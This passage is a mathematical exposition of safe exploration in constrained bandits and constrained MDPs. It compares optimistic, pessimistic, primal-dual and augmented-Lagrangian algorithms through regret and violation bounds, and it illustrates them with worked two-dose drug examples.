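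Chen and colleagues charge each pull of arm i the larger of Δ_i and Γ_i, so their total bounds both regret and positive violation. Its expected value is at most, up to lower-order terms, the sum over all other arms of

max(Δ_i, Γ_i) · log T / max( kl(r_i, r⋆), kl(c_i, τ) )

Here r_i and c_i are the arm's mean reward and cost, and kl(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data distinguish a coin with bias p from one with bias q. Each divergence enters the formula only if the arm has the corresponding fault. Since kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)², an arm whose larger gap is 0.1 contributes at most 5 log T, or about 69 over a million rounds. A separate bound of order √(AT log T) holds regardless of the gaps.

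The logarithmic upper bound is close to the best possible. Any algorithm that rarely pulls bad arms on every instance must, in the long run, pull arm i at least log T divided by the sum of the two divergences times. The upper bound divides by the larger divergence instead, so the bounds match for an arm with one fault and differ by at most a factor of two for an arm with both.

The learner can use Thompson sampling instead of the upper bound on reward without changing the guarantee. Using a single random draw instead of the lower bound on cost does not work, because if the best arm's cost is exactly τ, about half of the draws exceed τ however much data the learner has, and the learner keeps rejecting that arm. Chen and colleagues instead use a low quantile of the posterior distribution of the cost, and lower it further as the rounds go on.

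They tested these methods on published results from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug, with a limit of 0.21 on the infection rate. The last column gives the value of their formula for each dose.

| Dose | Efficacy | Infection rate | Contribution to the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 | 4.5 log T |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 | 3.8 log T |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 | none (best safe dose) |
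| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 | 125 log T |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 | 4.3 log T |

Nearly all of the bound comes from the 150 mg dose, which is safe and almost as effective as the best one. Over 50,000 rounds it contributes about 1,350, although giving this dose to everyone would lose only 200. Gap-dependent bounds are weak when a gap is this small. In the simulations, every method stayed well within its bound, and the version with Thompson sampling for reward and a posterior quantile for cost did best.

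Chen and colleagues also compared double optimism with two methods that constrain mixtures of arms, including the pessimistic method of Pacchiano and colleagues. In a four-arm problem with a single best safe arm, double optimism pulled the unsafe arm about 550 times in 50,000 rounds, while the other two pulled it at least 8,000 times. The formula for the number of unsafe pulls, log T/kl(0.6, 0.5), gives about 540. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, which allow unsafe arms as long as the average cost is low enough.

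### Polytopes and the constraints active at the optimum

Linear bandits can also have logarithmic regret if the feasible set is a known polytope. An optimistic learner then always plays one of the polytope's finitely many corners. If every suboptimal corner has regret at least Δ, the learner can play one only when u_t ≥ Δ. The regret in that round is at most u_t, which is at most u_t²/Δ, so the total regret is at most Q/Δ.

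When some constraints are unknown, the learner can locate the corners only to within about 1/√t after t rounds, so it may play infinitely many slightly different points around each one. In d dimensions, a corner is a point where d independent constraints are active, meaning they hold with equality. To handle the infinitely many points, Gangrade and colleagues count sets of constraints instead. They prove that DOSS always plays a point where some d constraints are active for plausible values of the unknown parameters, and there are only finitely many such sets of d constraints.

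Their example has two dimensions:

maximise x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1/2, x₂ ≤ x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0

The learner knows every constraint except the first. The optimum is (1, 1/2), with reward 2, where the first and third constraints are active. The learner might instead choose a point where the first and second are active. These two constraints actually meet at (1/2, 1/2), where the reward is 1.5. If the learner's uncertainty is u, it can play as far out as (1/2 + u, 1/2 + u), where the reward is 1.5 + 3u. DOSS never loses more than u, so its reward must be at least 2 − u. It can therefore choose such a point only if u is at least 1/8.

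The second and third constraints meet at (1, 1), which exceeds the unknown limit by 1/2. DOSS can play this point only while u is at least 1/2. Every wrong pair of constraints has a minimum u below which DOSS cannot choose it, and the smallest of these minimums, here 1/8, is the gap Γ. DOSS can therefore choose a wrong set of constraints in at most Q/Γ² rounds, and it loses at most Q/Γ total reward in those rounds.

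In the remaining rounds, only the right constraints are active. DOSS then loses no reward at all, because it places the unknown boundary as far out as the data allow. In the example it plays x₁ = 1 and the largest plausible x₂, which is at least 1/2. The resulting bounds are

regret of order d² log² T/Γ, positive violation Õ(d√T)

The regret here counts only the positive part of each round's loss, so the extra reward from unsafe points does not reduce it.

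The proof requires any d constraints active at the optimum to be linearly independent, which rules out, for example, the same constraint appearing twice. Gangrade and colleagues believe a better proof could do without this condition. But the dependence on 1/Γ is unavoidable in general.

The logarithmic bound improves on √(TQ) only once T exceeds Q/Γ², which is 64Q in the example. If we keep only the leading term of the paper's Q, this is about 90,000 rounds.

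### Why one of the two totals must grow like √T

DOSS has polylogarithmic regret, but its violation bound is of order √T. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make both regret and total violation polylogarithmic on all such problems. In their construction, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and receives mean reward x and mean cost ax. The cost threshold is 1/4, and the unknown slope a is either (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2.

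For κ = 0.01, the best safe action is about 0.505 with the smaller slope and 0.495 with the larger one. With standard normal noise, the learner needs about 1/κ² = 10,000 rounds to tell the two slopes apart. Until then, playing above the midpoint exceeds the threshold by at least κ/4 if the slope is the larger one. Playing below it loses at least κ/2 in reward if the slope is the smaller one. With κ = 1/√T, the uncertainty lasts for the whole run, and in at least one of the two cases

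max(expected regret, expected positive violation) ≥ √T/64

The theorem shows that every algorithm has at least one hard instance, but an algorithm can still do well on others. For example, one that always plays 0.495 has zero regret and zero violation when that is the best safe action. Gangrade and Saligrama later describe the bound as holding "no matter the instance", which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. Still, the construction is simple enough to fit into almost any class of problems with unknown linear constraints.

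The difficulty here is finding the exact edge of the safe set, whereas ordinary √T lower bounds rely on actions with almost equal rewards. The wrong corners are easy to recognise, since x = 0 loses at least 0.4 in reward and x = 1 exceeds the threshold by at least 1/8. A pessimistic learner stays slightly inside its estimate of the edge, which gives zero violation and regret of order √T. DOSS stays slightly outside, so its violation, rather than its regret, is of order √T.

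Most of that violation comes from small excesses. The violation summed over rounds with an excess above ε is at most Q/ε, which is polylogarithmic for fixed ε. This bound holds for every ε simultaneously, so the learner does not have to choose one. The squared excesses also sum to at most Q, so the total harm from side effects whose harm grows with the square of the excess would be polylogarithmic too.

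Regret and violation can both be polylogarithmic when the learner does not have to find the exact edge of the safe set. This happens when the set of actions is finite, as with unrelated arms, or when the unknown cost parameters can take only finitely many known values, for example when each one records whether a drug binds to a certain receptor. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu) shows a similar difficulty when the goal is only to find the best safe policy, because identifying that policy exactly is statistically unstable.

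### Why choosing an action is hard

DOSS has to solve an NP-hard problem in every round. Part of the difficulty exists even when the constraints are known, because the upper confidence bound on reward is a convex function of x, and maximising it can require comparing a very large number of corners of the feasible set.

Unknown constraints add a second difficulty, because the set of allowed actions need not be convex. Suppose the cost vector's second component is 1 and its first could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, the actions (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) are both allowed, since each could have a cost as low as 0.25. Their midpoint (0, 0.5) has a cost of exactly 0.5 and is not allowed. Each plausible choice of cost vectors gives a polytope of allowed actions, and DOSS has to search the union of these polytopes, whereas a pessimistic learner searches their intersection,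 which is convex.

Replacing each ellipsoid with a polytope, as is usual, makes the search finite, but DOSS must still solve (2d)^(m+1) convex problems per round. That is 16 in the two-dimensional example, and it grows exponentially with m. The larger confidence sets raise the bounds to d³ log² T/Γ for regret and d^{3/2}√T for violation. R-COLTS avoids the search by sampling.

### Simulations against a pessimistic method

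Gangrade and colleagues ran this relaxed version of DOSS on their two-dimensional example 30 times, for 10,000 rounds each. They compared it with Safe-LTS, which received (0, 0) as its baseline, with a margin of 0.5.

| Average over 30 runs | DOSS | Safe-LTS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret | about 0 | over 7,000 |
| Positive violation | about 800 | about 0 |

DOSS's regret rose to about 100 in a few runs. In most runs it chose a wrong set of constraints fewer than 100 times. Its violation averaged 0.08 per round, or 16% of the 0.5 threshold. When Gangrade and colleagues counted only rounds with an excess above 0.05, the total almost stopped growing after about 5,000 rounds.

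Safe-LTS lost about 0.7 per round, when the best safe action earns 2. Its cost was on average about 0.3 below the threshold, so after 10,000 rounds it had still spent most of its time far inside the safe set. (The main text of the paper gives its regret as 3,000, but the appendix shows that this figure is the accumulated slack in the cost.)

Gangrade and colleagues conclude that DOSS approaches the edge of the safe set much faster from outside than Safe-LTS does from inside. However, they compared DOSS with only one pessimistic method on one problem, and the run was too short for the logarithmic regret bound to improve on √(TQ). The 800 units of excess side effects and 7,000 units of lost benefit are also not on a common scale, so how much the difference matters depends on the application.

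## Primal-dual methods with upper confidence bounds

DOSS is slow because it has to search an awkwardly shaped set of allowed actions in every round. A primal-dual method avoids this search by using a multiplier to penalise cost. It plays whatever looks best under that penalty, then adjusts the multiplier according to the cost incurred. Each round requires only the same kind of optimisation as an unconstrained learner, which for an episodic process is ordinary backward induction. However, the standard guarantees cover only signed violation, so cautious rounds can offset unsafe ones.

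### Finding the right price

In the earlier example of the doctor's two doses, the high dose has reward 1 and cost 1, the low dose has reward 0.4 and cost 0, and the threshold is 0.5. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the high dose is worth 1 − λ and the low dose 0.4. The doctor prefers the high dose when λ is below 0.6 and the low dose when λ is above 0.6. At λ = 0.6 she is indifferent, and the Lagrangian of either dose is 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7, which is the reward of the best safe policy, the coin toss.

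Suppose the doctor knows the means but has not worked out this equilibrium price. She starts at λ = 0 and, after each patient, raises the price by η times the amount by which the cost exceeded 0.5, or lowers it by η times the shortfall. With η = 0.01, each high dose adds 0.005 to the price and each low dose subtracts 0.005. The first 120 patients get the high dose, which brings the price to 0.6. From then on, the price stays within 0.005 of 0.6 and she alternates between the doses.

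Until the update clips it at zero, the dual variable equals η times the signed violation so far, so a value of 0.6 means a signed violation of 60, no matter how many patients follow. Her regret is −36, because each of the first 120 patients yielded 0.3 more reward than the coin toss would have.

With a step size of 0.1, the dual variable would reach equilibrium after 12 patients instead of 120, with a signed violation of only 6. In more complicated problems, though, a large step makes the dual variable swing widely around the equilibrium, which reduces reward. The usual compromise is a step size of order 1/√T.

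### The loop with unknown rewards and costs

When the means are unknown, the learner uses an upper confidence bound r̂_t(π) on the reward of each policy π and a lower confidence bound ĉ_t(π) on its cost. In each round it does the following:

1. It plays the policy π_t that maximises r̂_t(π) − λ_t ĉ_t(π).
2. It observes a reward and a cost, and updates its estimates.
3. It sets λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η(ĉ_t(π_t) − τ)).

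Some versions use the observed cost in step 3 instead of the lower bound. With m constraints, the learner keeps m dual variables and updates each separately.

For unrelated arms, step 1 computes each arm's estimated reward, minus the multiplier λ_t times its estimated cost, plus (1 + λ_t) times the error bar. A larger λ_t increases the exploration bonus because errors in the cost estimate then matter more. Some arm always attains the maximum, so the learner never needs to randomize. It approximates the best mixture by switching between arms over time.

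### How high the price can be

The learner needs some idea of how large the equilibrium price λ⋆ can be, and the Slater margin provides it. At the price λ⋆, no policy has a Lagrangian above r⋆, the reward of the best safe policy. Apply this to a policy with reward r̄ whose cost is ρ below the threshold. Its Lagrangian is r̄ + λ⋆ρ, so

λ⋆ ≤ (r⋆ − r̄)/ρ

With any larger Lagrange multiplier, the cautious policy's weighted reduction in cost would exceed its loss in reward, so it would have a higher Lagrangian value than the optimal policy.

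For the low dose, the bound is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.6, which is exact. The clinic's policy of giving the high dose to 49% of patients has a margin of only 0.01, but its reward is 0.694, so the bound is again 0.6. A small margin therefore does not by itself imply a large Lagrange multiplier. But the learner usually doesn't know r⋆ − r̄ and has to replace it with the largest possible difference. In a bandit, that difference is 1, which gives bounds of 2 and 100 for these two policies. In an episodic process with H steps, it is H, so the bound is H/ρ. With several constraints, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers.

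The same ratio appeared in the pessimistic methods. OPB widens its reward intervals by a factor of 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). This is one plus twice the bound on the dual variable, calculated from the baseline with r⋆ replaced by 1. With the low dose as baseline, the factor stays at 3.4. In the primal-dual loop, the corresponding factor is 1 + λ_t, which settles near 1.6.

### Why regret and signed violation grow like √T

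The proof combines optimism with a standard argument about gradient steps. Write r̂_t and ĉ_t for the bounds on the policy actually played. The best safe policy was also available in step 1, its optimistic reward is at least r⋆, and its optimistic cost is at most τ. Therefore

r⋆ − r̂_t ≤ −λ_t (ĉ_t − τ)

This holds at any price, so the learner can start with a price that is badly wrong.

The second step follows the squared distance between λ_t and an arbitrary comparison price λ ≥ 0. Expanding the square after each update and summing over rounds, starting from λ_1 = 0, gives

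Σ (λ − λ_t)(ĉ_t − τ) ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where G is the largest possible value of |ĉ_t − τ|. The cut-off at zero causes no difficulty, because it only moves the price closer to λ. The first term on the right reflects the time it takes to reach λ and the second the overshooting.

Finally, the proof replaces the optimistic values with the true ones. Let E bound the sum of the error bars, for reward and for cost. By the arguments for unconstrained learning, E is Õ(√(AT)) for unrelated arms and Õ(d√T) for linear bandits. Adding everything up,

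regret + λ · (signed violation) ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 + (1 + λ)E

The comparison price λ appears only in the proof, so one inequality can yield both bounds. Choose the step size η = Λ/(G√T) for some number Λ. Setting λ = 0 gives

regret ≤ ΛG√T/2 + E

For the violation, set λ = Λ. The regret on the left could be negative and hide a large violation, but unsafe policies beat r⋆ by at most λ⋆ per unit of excess cost, so the regret is at least −λ⋆ times the signed violation. If Λ is at least 2λ⋆, dividing by Λ − λ⋆ gives

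signed violation ≤ 2G√T + 2(1 + 1/Λ)E

In the two-dose example with known means, E = 0, G = 0.5 and Λ = 1.2. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on regret is 30 and the bound on signed violation is 100. With this step size, the actual regret is about −15 and the actual signed violation is about 25.

Efroni and colleagues set Λ equal to the bound (r⋆ − r̄)/ρ, but the theorem they apply requires Λ ≥ 2λ⋆. With the low dose as the cautious policy, Λ and λ⋆ would both be 0.6, and the last step of the proof would divide by zero. Doubling Λ repairs the proof and changes the bounds only by constant factors. The learner must know a suitable Λ, since the step size depends on it, but does not have to know any safe policy.

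### Tightening the threshold

If the signed violation is at most C√T, the learner can remove it by running the same loop with a slightly lower threshold, τ − ε. The signed violation of the original threshold τ is then at most C√T − εT, which is zero for ε = C/√T.

The best policy for the tighter threshold earns less reward. Mixing the best safe policy with a policy of margin ρ, with weight ε/ρ on the latter, meets the tighter threshold and loses ε(r⋆ − r̄)/ρ per round. With ε = C/√T, the total loss over T rounds is C√T · (r⋆ − r̄)/ρ, so the regret is still of order √T. In the two-dose example, a violation bound of 100 over 10,000 rounds requires a threshold of 0.49. The best policy for that threshold gives the high dose to 49% of patients and earns 0.694 per round, so the doctor gives up about 60 units of reward in total to remove a violation of up to 100.

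The tighter problem must still have a solution, which requires ε ≤ ρ and therefore at least C²/ρ² rounds. A fixed ε also guarantees only that the total is within the limit at the end of the run. To keep it there from some point onwards, the learner needs an ε that starts large and shrinks over time.

### The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm for bandits

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021) use a shrinking ε of this kind in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*. In each round, the learner sees a context drawn at random, such as a patient's medical record, and chooses among finitely many actions. Rewards are linear in d known features. In the main version of the problem, the learner sees the cost of every action before choosing, so costs can be any function of context and action. This suits a hospital that knows how many nurses each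 ward would need for a patient but not how well the patient would recover there.

Measure costs relative to their thresholds, so that a positive number means an excess. For each constraint i, the learner keeps a running total Q_i, which starts at zero. In round t it plays the action with the largest value of

(upper bound on reward) − Σ_i Q_i · (cost i) / v_t

and then updates each total by

Q_i ← max(0, Q_i + cost i + ε_t)

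The dual variable for constraint i is therefore Q_i/v_t. The paper sets ε_t = m^{3/4} √(6/t) and v_t = ρ m^{1/4} √(2t/3), so the learner must know a Slater margin ρ or a lower bound on it. Apart from the m updates, each round takes no more computation than ordinary upper confidence bounds for linear bandits. OPLB, by comparison, must construct a set of safe policies in every round.

The violation bound comes from two facts about Q_i. First, Q_i is at least the sum of all excesses and all the ε_t so far, so the total excess after t rounds is at most Q_i minus a quantity of order √t. Second, Q_i can't grow much faster than √t. Once Q_i is large compared with v_t, the cost term dominates the choice of action, and because some policy has margin ρ, the learner can reduce the Q_i by a constant amount per round on average. ε_t and v_t are set so that the sum of the ε_t eventually exceeds Q_i.

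Liu, Shi and colleagues prove that the regret is

Õ( (m^{3/4}/ρ + d) √T )

plus a constant of order m³/ρ³. The expected cumulative cost can exceed its limit only during an initial period of order m⁴/ρ² + m³/ρ⁴ rounds, up to logarithms. The length of this period does not depend on T. The paper calls this zero constraint violation, but it is zero signed violation. In addition, the probability that the realised total of the costs exceeds its limit falls exponentially in √t.

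The constants are large. For one constraint and ρ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a total within the limit only after about 247,000 rounds. In the two-dose example, a doctor who already knows the rewards gives the first patient the high dose, and the dual variable then rises so much that the next 75 or so patients get the low dose. Her total exceeds the limit after the first patient and at no later point. After a million patients it is about 4,700 below the limit, and this excess caution has lost her about 2,800 units of reward. The algorithm therefore tightens the constraint much more than this example requires.

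If the learner sees costs only after acting, the costs must be linear in known features so that the method can use confidence bounds for them too. The regret is then Õ((d/ρ)√T + d⁴/ρ³), and the initial period now depends on T, growing to order (d²/ρ⁴) log² T.

In a simulation on hospital data, the learner assigned incoming patients to six wards, subject to limits on capacity, fairness and nursing. The reward was for avoiding readmission within 30 days. The cumulative violations of the three types of constraint reached zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds. These figures come from one representative run of 10,000 rounds. The run used ε_t = 1/√t, which is less than half of what the theorem prescribes even for a single constraint.

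The paper also reports that its algorithm had much lower regret than OPB on a four-armed bandit with a cost limit of 0.5. The arms had mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so every arm was safe, and the best arm's mean cost was well below the limit. The comparison shows how much reward OPB loses through unnecessary caution, but it gives little evidence about problems in which the constraint changes the best policy.

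### OptDual-CMDP

Efroni and colleagues apply the loop to episodic processes in OptDual-CMDP, for a learner that knows neither the rewards and costs nor the transition probabilities. At the start of each episode, the learner has

- an upper bound on the reward and a lower bound on each cost, for every state, action and step
- an interval for the probability of every possible transition

The algorithm then works backwards from the last step. In each state, it picks the action with the highest value under the most favourable transition probabilities within the intervals, where value is the optimistic reward minus the optimistic costs weighted by their dual variables. Before playing the resulting policy, it updates each dual variable by the policy's optimistic excess cost, with step size Λ/(H√(mK)).

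The alternative is to solve a linear program that includes the constraints. If the transition probabilities are also variables, the program has about S²AH unknowns, which is 2 million for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. A simpler program uses the estimated probabilities and adds an exploration bonus to account for their errors. It has only SAH unknowns, or 20,000, but Efroni and colleagues found no efficient way to keep its value estimates within their possible range. Its regret bound therefore contains a lower-order term of S²AH⁴(NH + S), where N is the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. In the same example with N = 100, this term is 34 trillion, while the corresponding term for OptDual-CMDP, (√N + H)H²SA, is 12 million.

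The theorem for OptDual-CMDP assumes that some policy meets every constraint strictly. Up to logarithms and lower-order terms, it gives

regret ≤ √(SNH⁴K) + Λ√(mH²K)

signed violation ≤ (1 + 1/Λ) √(mSNH⁴K)

These bounds have the same form as those for the general loop, with √(SNH⁴K) in place of E. They hold after every episode up to K.

As printed, the bounds seem to lack a factor of A under the root. With one state and one step, the problem is a bandit with A arms, whose worst-case regret is at least of order √(AK). The paper's lemma on visit counts contains the factor, so the main term should be √(SANH⁴K). If every state can follow every other, N equals S, and the corrected term exceeds the optimal unconstrained rate √(SAH³K) by a factor of √(SH), or about 45 in the example.

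Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corrected bound is then about 126,000√K. No learner can lose more than HK = 20K, so the bound improves on this trivial limit only when K exceeds 40 million episodes. If only five states can follow any given state and action, that threshold falls to 2 million.

### OptPrimalDual-CMDP and OPDOP

OptPrimalDual-CMDP makes each episode cheaper by improving the policy a little instead of solving for the best one. The learner evaluates its current policy, once for the reward and once for each cost, using the estimated transition probabilities and an exploration bonus. Since it works backwards here too, it can keep the estimates within range at every step. It combines them into a single value Q(s, a), the reward still to come minus the price of the cost still to come, and changes the policy by

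new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(η′ Q(s, a))

This is a mirror descent step. With the dual variable at zero and η′ = 0.1, a doctor who starts with an even chance of giving either dose would move to a 51.5% chance of giving the high dose.

Gradual improvement adds an error that grows with the size of Q, and Q grows with the prices, so the learner caps every price at Λ. The cap must still be high enough to deter violations, hence the condition relating Λ to λ⋆. The combined value can be as large as H(1 + mΛ), and the bounds become

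regret ≤ √(SNH⁴K) + (1 + mΛ)H²√K

signed violation ≤ (1 + 1/Λ) √(mSNH⁴K) + mH²√K

again without the factor of A in the first terms. The price now contributes (1 + mΛ)H²√K to the regret, compared with ΛH√(mK) for OptDual-CMDP. With one constraint and 20 steps, that is more than 20 times as much.

Both algorithms keep separate counts for every state and action, which is impractical when there are too many states to visit. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) replaces the counts with regression on features. Its algorithm, OPDOP, also takes a mirror descent step on the policy and updates the dual variable using the previous policy's estimated constraint violation. It then evaluates the new policy by least squares, with a bonus for uncertain feature directions, as in linear bandits. OPDOP is a variant of proximal policy optimisation, a popular method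 in applied reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can move the policy.

### Rewards that change between episodes

*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) allows the reward function to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Regret compares the learner with the best single safe policy in hindsight. The costs must still come from a fixed distribution, because if they could change arbitrarily too, no algorithm could guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation. After each episode, the learner sees the full reward and cost functions, including their values for actions it did not take, so it needs to explore only to learn the transition probabilities.

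Because last episode's rewards may be a poor guide to the next, the learner must not follow them too closely. The algorithm, UCPD, chooses an occupancy measure that maximises

H√K · (last reward) − Σ_i Q_i · (last cost i) − HK · (distance from the last occupancy measure)

among all those consistent with the confidence set for the transition probabilities. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the Q_i are running totals of excess cost, so the price of constraint i is Q_i/(H√K).

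Each update of Q_i pairs the new occupancy measure with the previous episode's costs. The violation bound therefore includes the total distance the occupancy measures move over the run. To keep this distance small, the learner recomputes the confidence set only when the number of visits to some state and action has doubled. The chosen measure can jump when the set is recomputed, but it moves slowly in between.

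Qiu and colleagues prove that regret and signed violation are both Õ(H S′ √(AK)), where S′ is the total number of states across all steps. If each step has its own copy of S states, then S′ = SH and the bound is Õ(H²S√(AK)). This equals the corrected main term for OptDual-CMDP when N = S, so arbitrary changes in the reward do not worsen the rate, though the learner gets much more feedback.

The theorem assumes that the optimal Lagrange multipliers stay bounded when the rewards are averaged over any √K consecutive episodes, and that the dual function, which they maximise, falls at no less than a minimum rate away from them. It does not require a strictly safe policy. The bound treats the minimum rate as a constant, but the limit on Q_i in the proof contains the inverse of that rate, so regret and violation can be much larger than the formula suggests when the dual function is very flat.

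### The bounds side by side

The table omits logarithms and lower-order terms and includes the missing factor of A. For OPDOP, it gives only the dependence on K that Qiu and colleagues report. They add that OPDOP's dependence on H is worse than their method's when both methods apply.

| Algorithm | What it assumes | Regret | Signed violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic-optimistic (linear bandits) | known Slater margin, costs visible before acting | (m^{3/4}/ρ + d)√T | 0 after a fixed time |
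| OptDual-CMDP | known price bound Λ | √(SANH⁴K) + Λ√(mH²K) | (1 + 1/Λ)√(mSANH⁴K) |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | known price bound Λ | √(SANH⁴K) + (1 + mΛ)H²√K | (1 + 1/Λ)√(mSANH⁴K) + mH²√K |
| UCPD | bounded optimal prices, full feedback | H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) |
| OPDOP | Slater's condition, linear structure | √K | √K |

None of these algorithms has a guarantee on positive violation better than the trivial bound, which grows linearly with the number of rounds. The three episodic bounds that show their dependence on S also exceed the unconstrained optimum by a factor of √(SH) when any state can follow any other. Later work has improved on both counts. According to Zuo and Stradi, a policy-optimisation method from 2025 achieves √K for both regret and positive violation. Liu, Li and Yang repeat the dual-variable updates many times within each episode, and under relaxed feasibility their method needs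 no more episodes than unconstrained learning, up to logarithmic factors. Tightening the threshold also controls signed violation in episodic processes, where OptPess-PrimalDual, an algorithm by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, uses it to keep the total below a constant.

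## When violations cancel in the total

Once the Lagrange multiplier in the two-dose example reaches 0.6, the doctor alternates between the doses. Her signed violation stays near 60 however many patients follow, but her positive violation rises by 0.5 with every second patient. More data would not stop this growth, because she already knows every mean in this example and the growth comes from how she responds to the multiplier.

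Her best policy switches from the high dose for everyone to the low dose for everyone as the Lagrange multiplier crosses 0.6. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 0.6, but the policy still jumps between these two extremes.

Her average policy therefore converges to the coin toss, but her latest policy does not converge. Convergence on average is enough if she learns in a simulator and then recommends a random draw from all her past policies, but it does not protect patients she treats while learning. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the latest policy's shortfall in reward and its violation both shrink to zero. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, add that averaging past policies is impractical in deep reinforcement learning, where each policy is a large neural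 network.

### Gradual updates go round in circles

OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes its policy a little at a time, so one might expect it to settle. Let p be the probability of the high dose. With exact knowledge of the means, the mirror descent step and the price update are

log(p/(1 − p)) ← log(p/(1 − p)) + η(0.6 − λ)

λ ← λ + η(p − 0.5)

If p starts at 0.5 and λ at 0, with η = 0.01, the low λ lets p rise to about 0.77 by the time λ reaches 0.6. λ keeps rising while p is above 0.5, so it is near 1.2 when p returns to 0.5, and this high λ pushes p down to about 0.23. The cycle takes about 1,300 patients and then repeats, with an average positive violation of about 0.09 per patient. Halving η doubles the length of each cycle but leaves the swings just as wide, so the positive violation still grows in proportion to T.

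### OptCMDP and the open question

Efroni and colleagues also give an algorithm, OptCMDP, that avoids this problem by putting the constraint directly into a linear program. In the two-dose example, the program includes the condition p ≤ 0.5 and returns the coin toss.

In an unknown episodic process, OptCMDP uses lower confidence bounds on the costs and searches for the most favourable transition probabilities as well as the best policy. The program would normally contain products of two unknowns, the probability of taking an action in a state and the probability of moving on to a given next state. OptCMDP treats each product as a single unknown,

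z_h(s, a, s′) = q_h(s, a) · P_h(s′ | s, a)

A confidence interval from l to u for the transition probability then becomes two linear conditions, which require z_h(s, a, s′) to be at least l times and at most u times the sum of z_h(s, a, ·) over all next states.

As with double optimism in linear bandits, the estimation error in each episode bounds both the excess cost and the loss in reward for that episode, so neither bound relies on cancellation between episodes.

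Summing them bounds the positive violation and the strong regret, which sums only the positive part of each episode's loss. Both bounds are of order √(SANH⁴K), up to lower-order terms, where N is again the largest number of possible next states. (Efroni and colleagues also print this bound without the factor of A, but Kitamura and colleagues include it.) The theorem assumes only that a feasible policy exists, so its bounds don't depend on a Slater margin.

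The drawback is computation, since the learner must solve this large program in every episode. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a primal-dual method could achieve similar bounds. They did not think a more careful proof would be enough, because the theorems they use for gradient steps guarantee feasibility only on average.

### A squared penalty

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the first answer by changing the penalty. For one constraint, their algorithm OptAug-CMDP chooses the policy that maximises

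V_r(π) − (1/(2η)) · max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − τ))²

and then updates the price as before, with optimistic estimates in place of the true values. This is the augmented Lagrangian method from convex optimisation. Because of the square, each further unit of cost is more expensive than the last, so the best response can be a mixture.

In the two-dose example with η = 1, the first patient gets the high dose, which raises the Lagrange multiplier to 0.5. The second patient gets it with probability 0.6, which raises the multiplier to 0.6. From the third patient on, the best response is to give the high dose with probability 0.5, and the multiplier stays at 0.6. The total positive violation over the run is 0.6.

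With unknown transitions, strong regret and total positive violation are both of order √K. A bound on total positive violation also limits how many episodes can be badly unsafe, while a bound on signed violation does not. For example, if total positive violation is at most 1,000 after a million episodes, at most 20,000 of them can exceed the threshold by 0.05 or more.

But the square of an expected total cost is not a sum of per-step costs, so backward induction no longer finds the best policy. OptAug-CMDP uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the penalty with a linear approximation, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, and repeats. Each episode therefore requires solving a series of these MDPs.

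The assumption is also strong. The learner must know a baseline and a lower bound on its margin g, and it plays only this baseline at the start. The proof needs this phase to ensure that the baseline remains strictly safe in every optimistic model the algorithm later selects. Up to constants and logarithms, the phase lasts

max{ S²AH³/g, SANH⁴/g² }

episodes. For 100 states, any of which can follow any other, 10 actions, 20 steps and g = 1, this is 16 billion. A learner with such a baseline could also aim for no violations at all.

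### How regularisation damps the cycle

In the following year, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved a sublinear bound for a method as cheap per episode as OptPrimalDual-CMDP. They adapted an idea that Ding and colleagues had analysed for a known process with one constraint. The method adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + ν · (entropy of π) + (ν/2) · λ²

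Entropy measures how random the policy is. The policy maximises this expression, so the entropy term pulls it towards choosing all actions equally often. The price minimises it, so the squared term pulls the price towards zero. In the two-dose example, the updates become

log(p/(1 − p)) ← (1 − ην) · log(p/(1 − p)) + η(0.6 − λ)

λ ← (1 − ην) · λ + η(p − 0.5)

Without the new terms, the policy does not change while the price is 0.6, even if p is 0.77. The policy and the price each turn back only after the other has gone too far. The factor 1 − ην corrects each one directly, so neither depends entirely on the other's errors.

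The pull has to outweigh a small outward drift. A step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle, and the same happens here. Near the equilibrium, with the two coordinates suitably scaled, each round multiplies the squared distance by about

(1 − ην)² + η²/4

For ν = 0 this is slightly more than 1, so the cycle widens until clipping the Lagrange multiplier at zero stops it. For ν = 0.1 and η = 0.01 it is less than 1, and the distance halves about every 700 patients. The distance shrinks only if the step size is small compared with ν.

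The general proof has the same two parts. The distance from the regularised solution combines a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the policy and a squared difference for the Lagrange multiplier. If the learner can evaluate policies exactly, this distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ην per episode, down to a floor of order η/ν. Estimation errors raise this floor.

### What the regularisation costs

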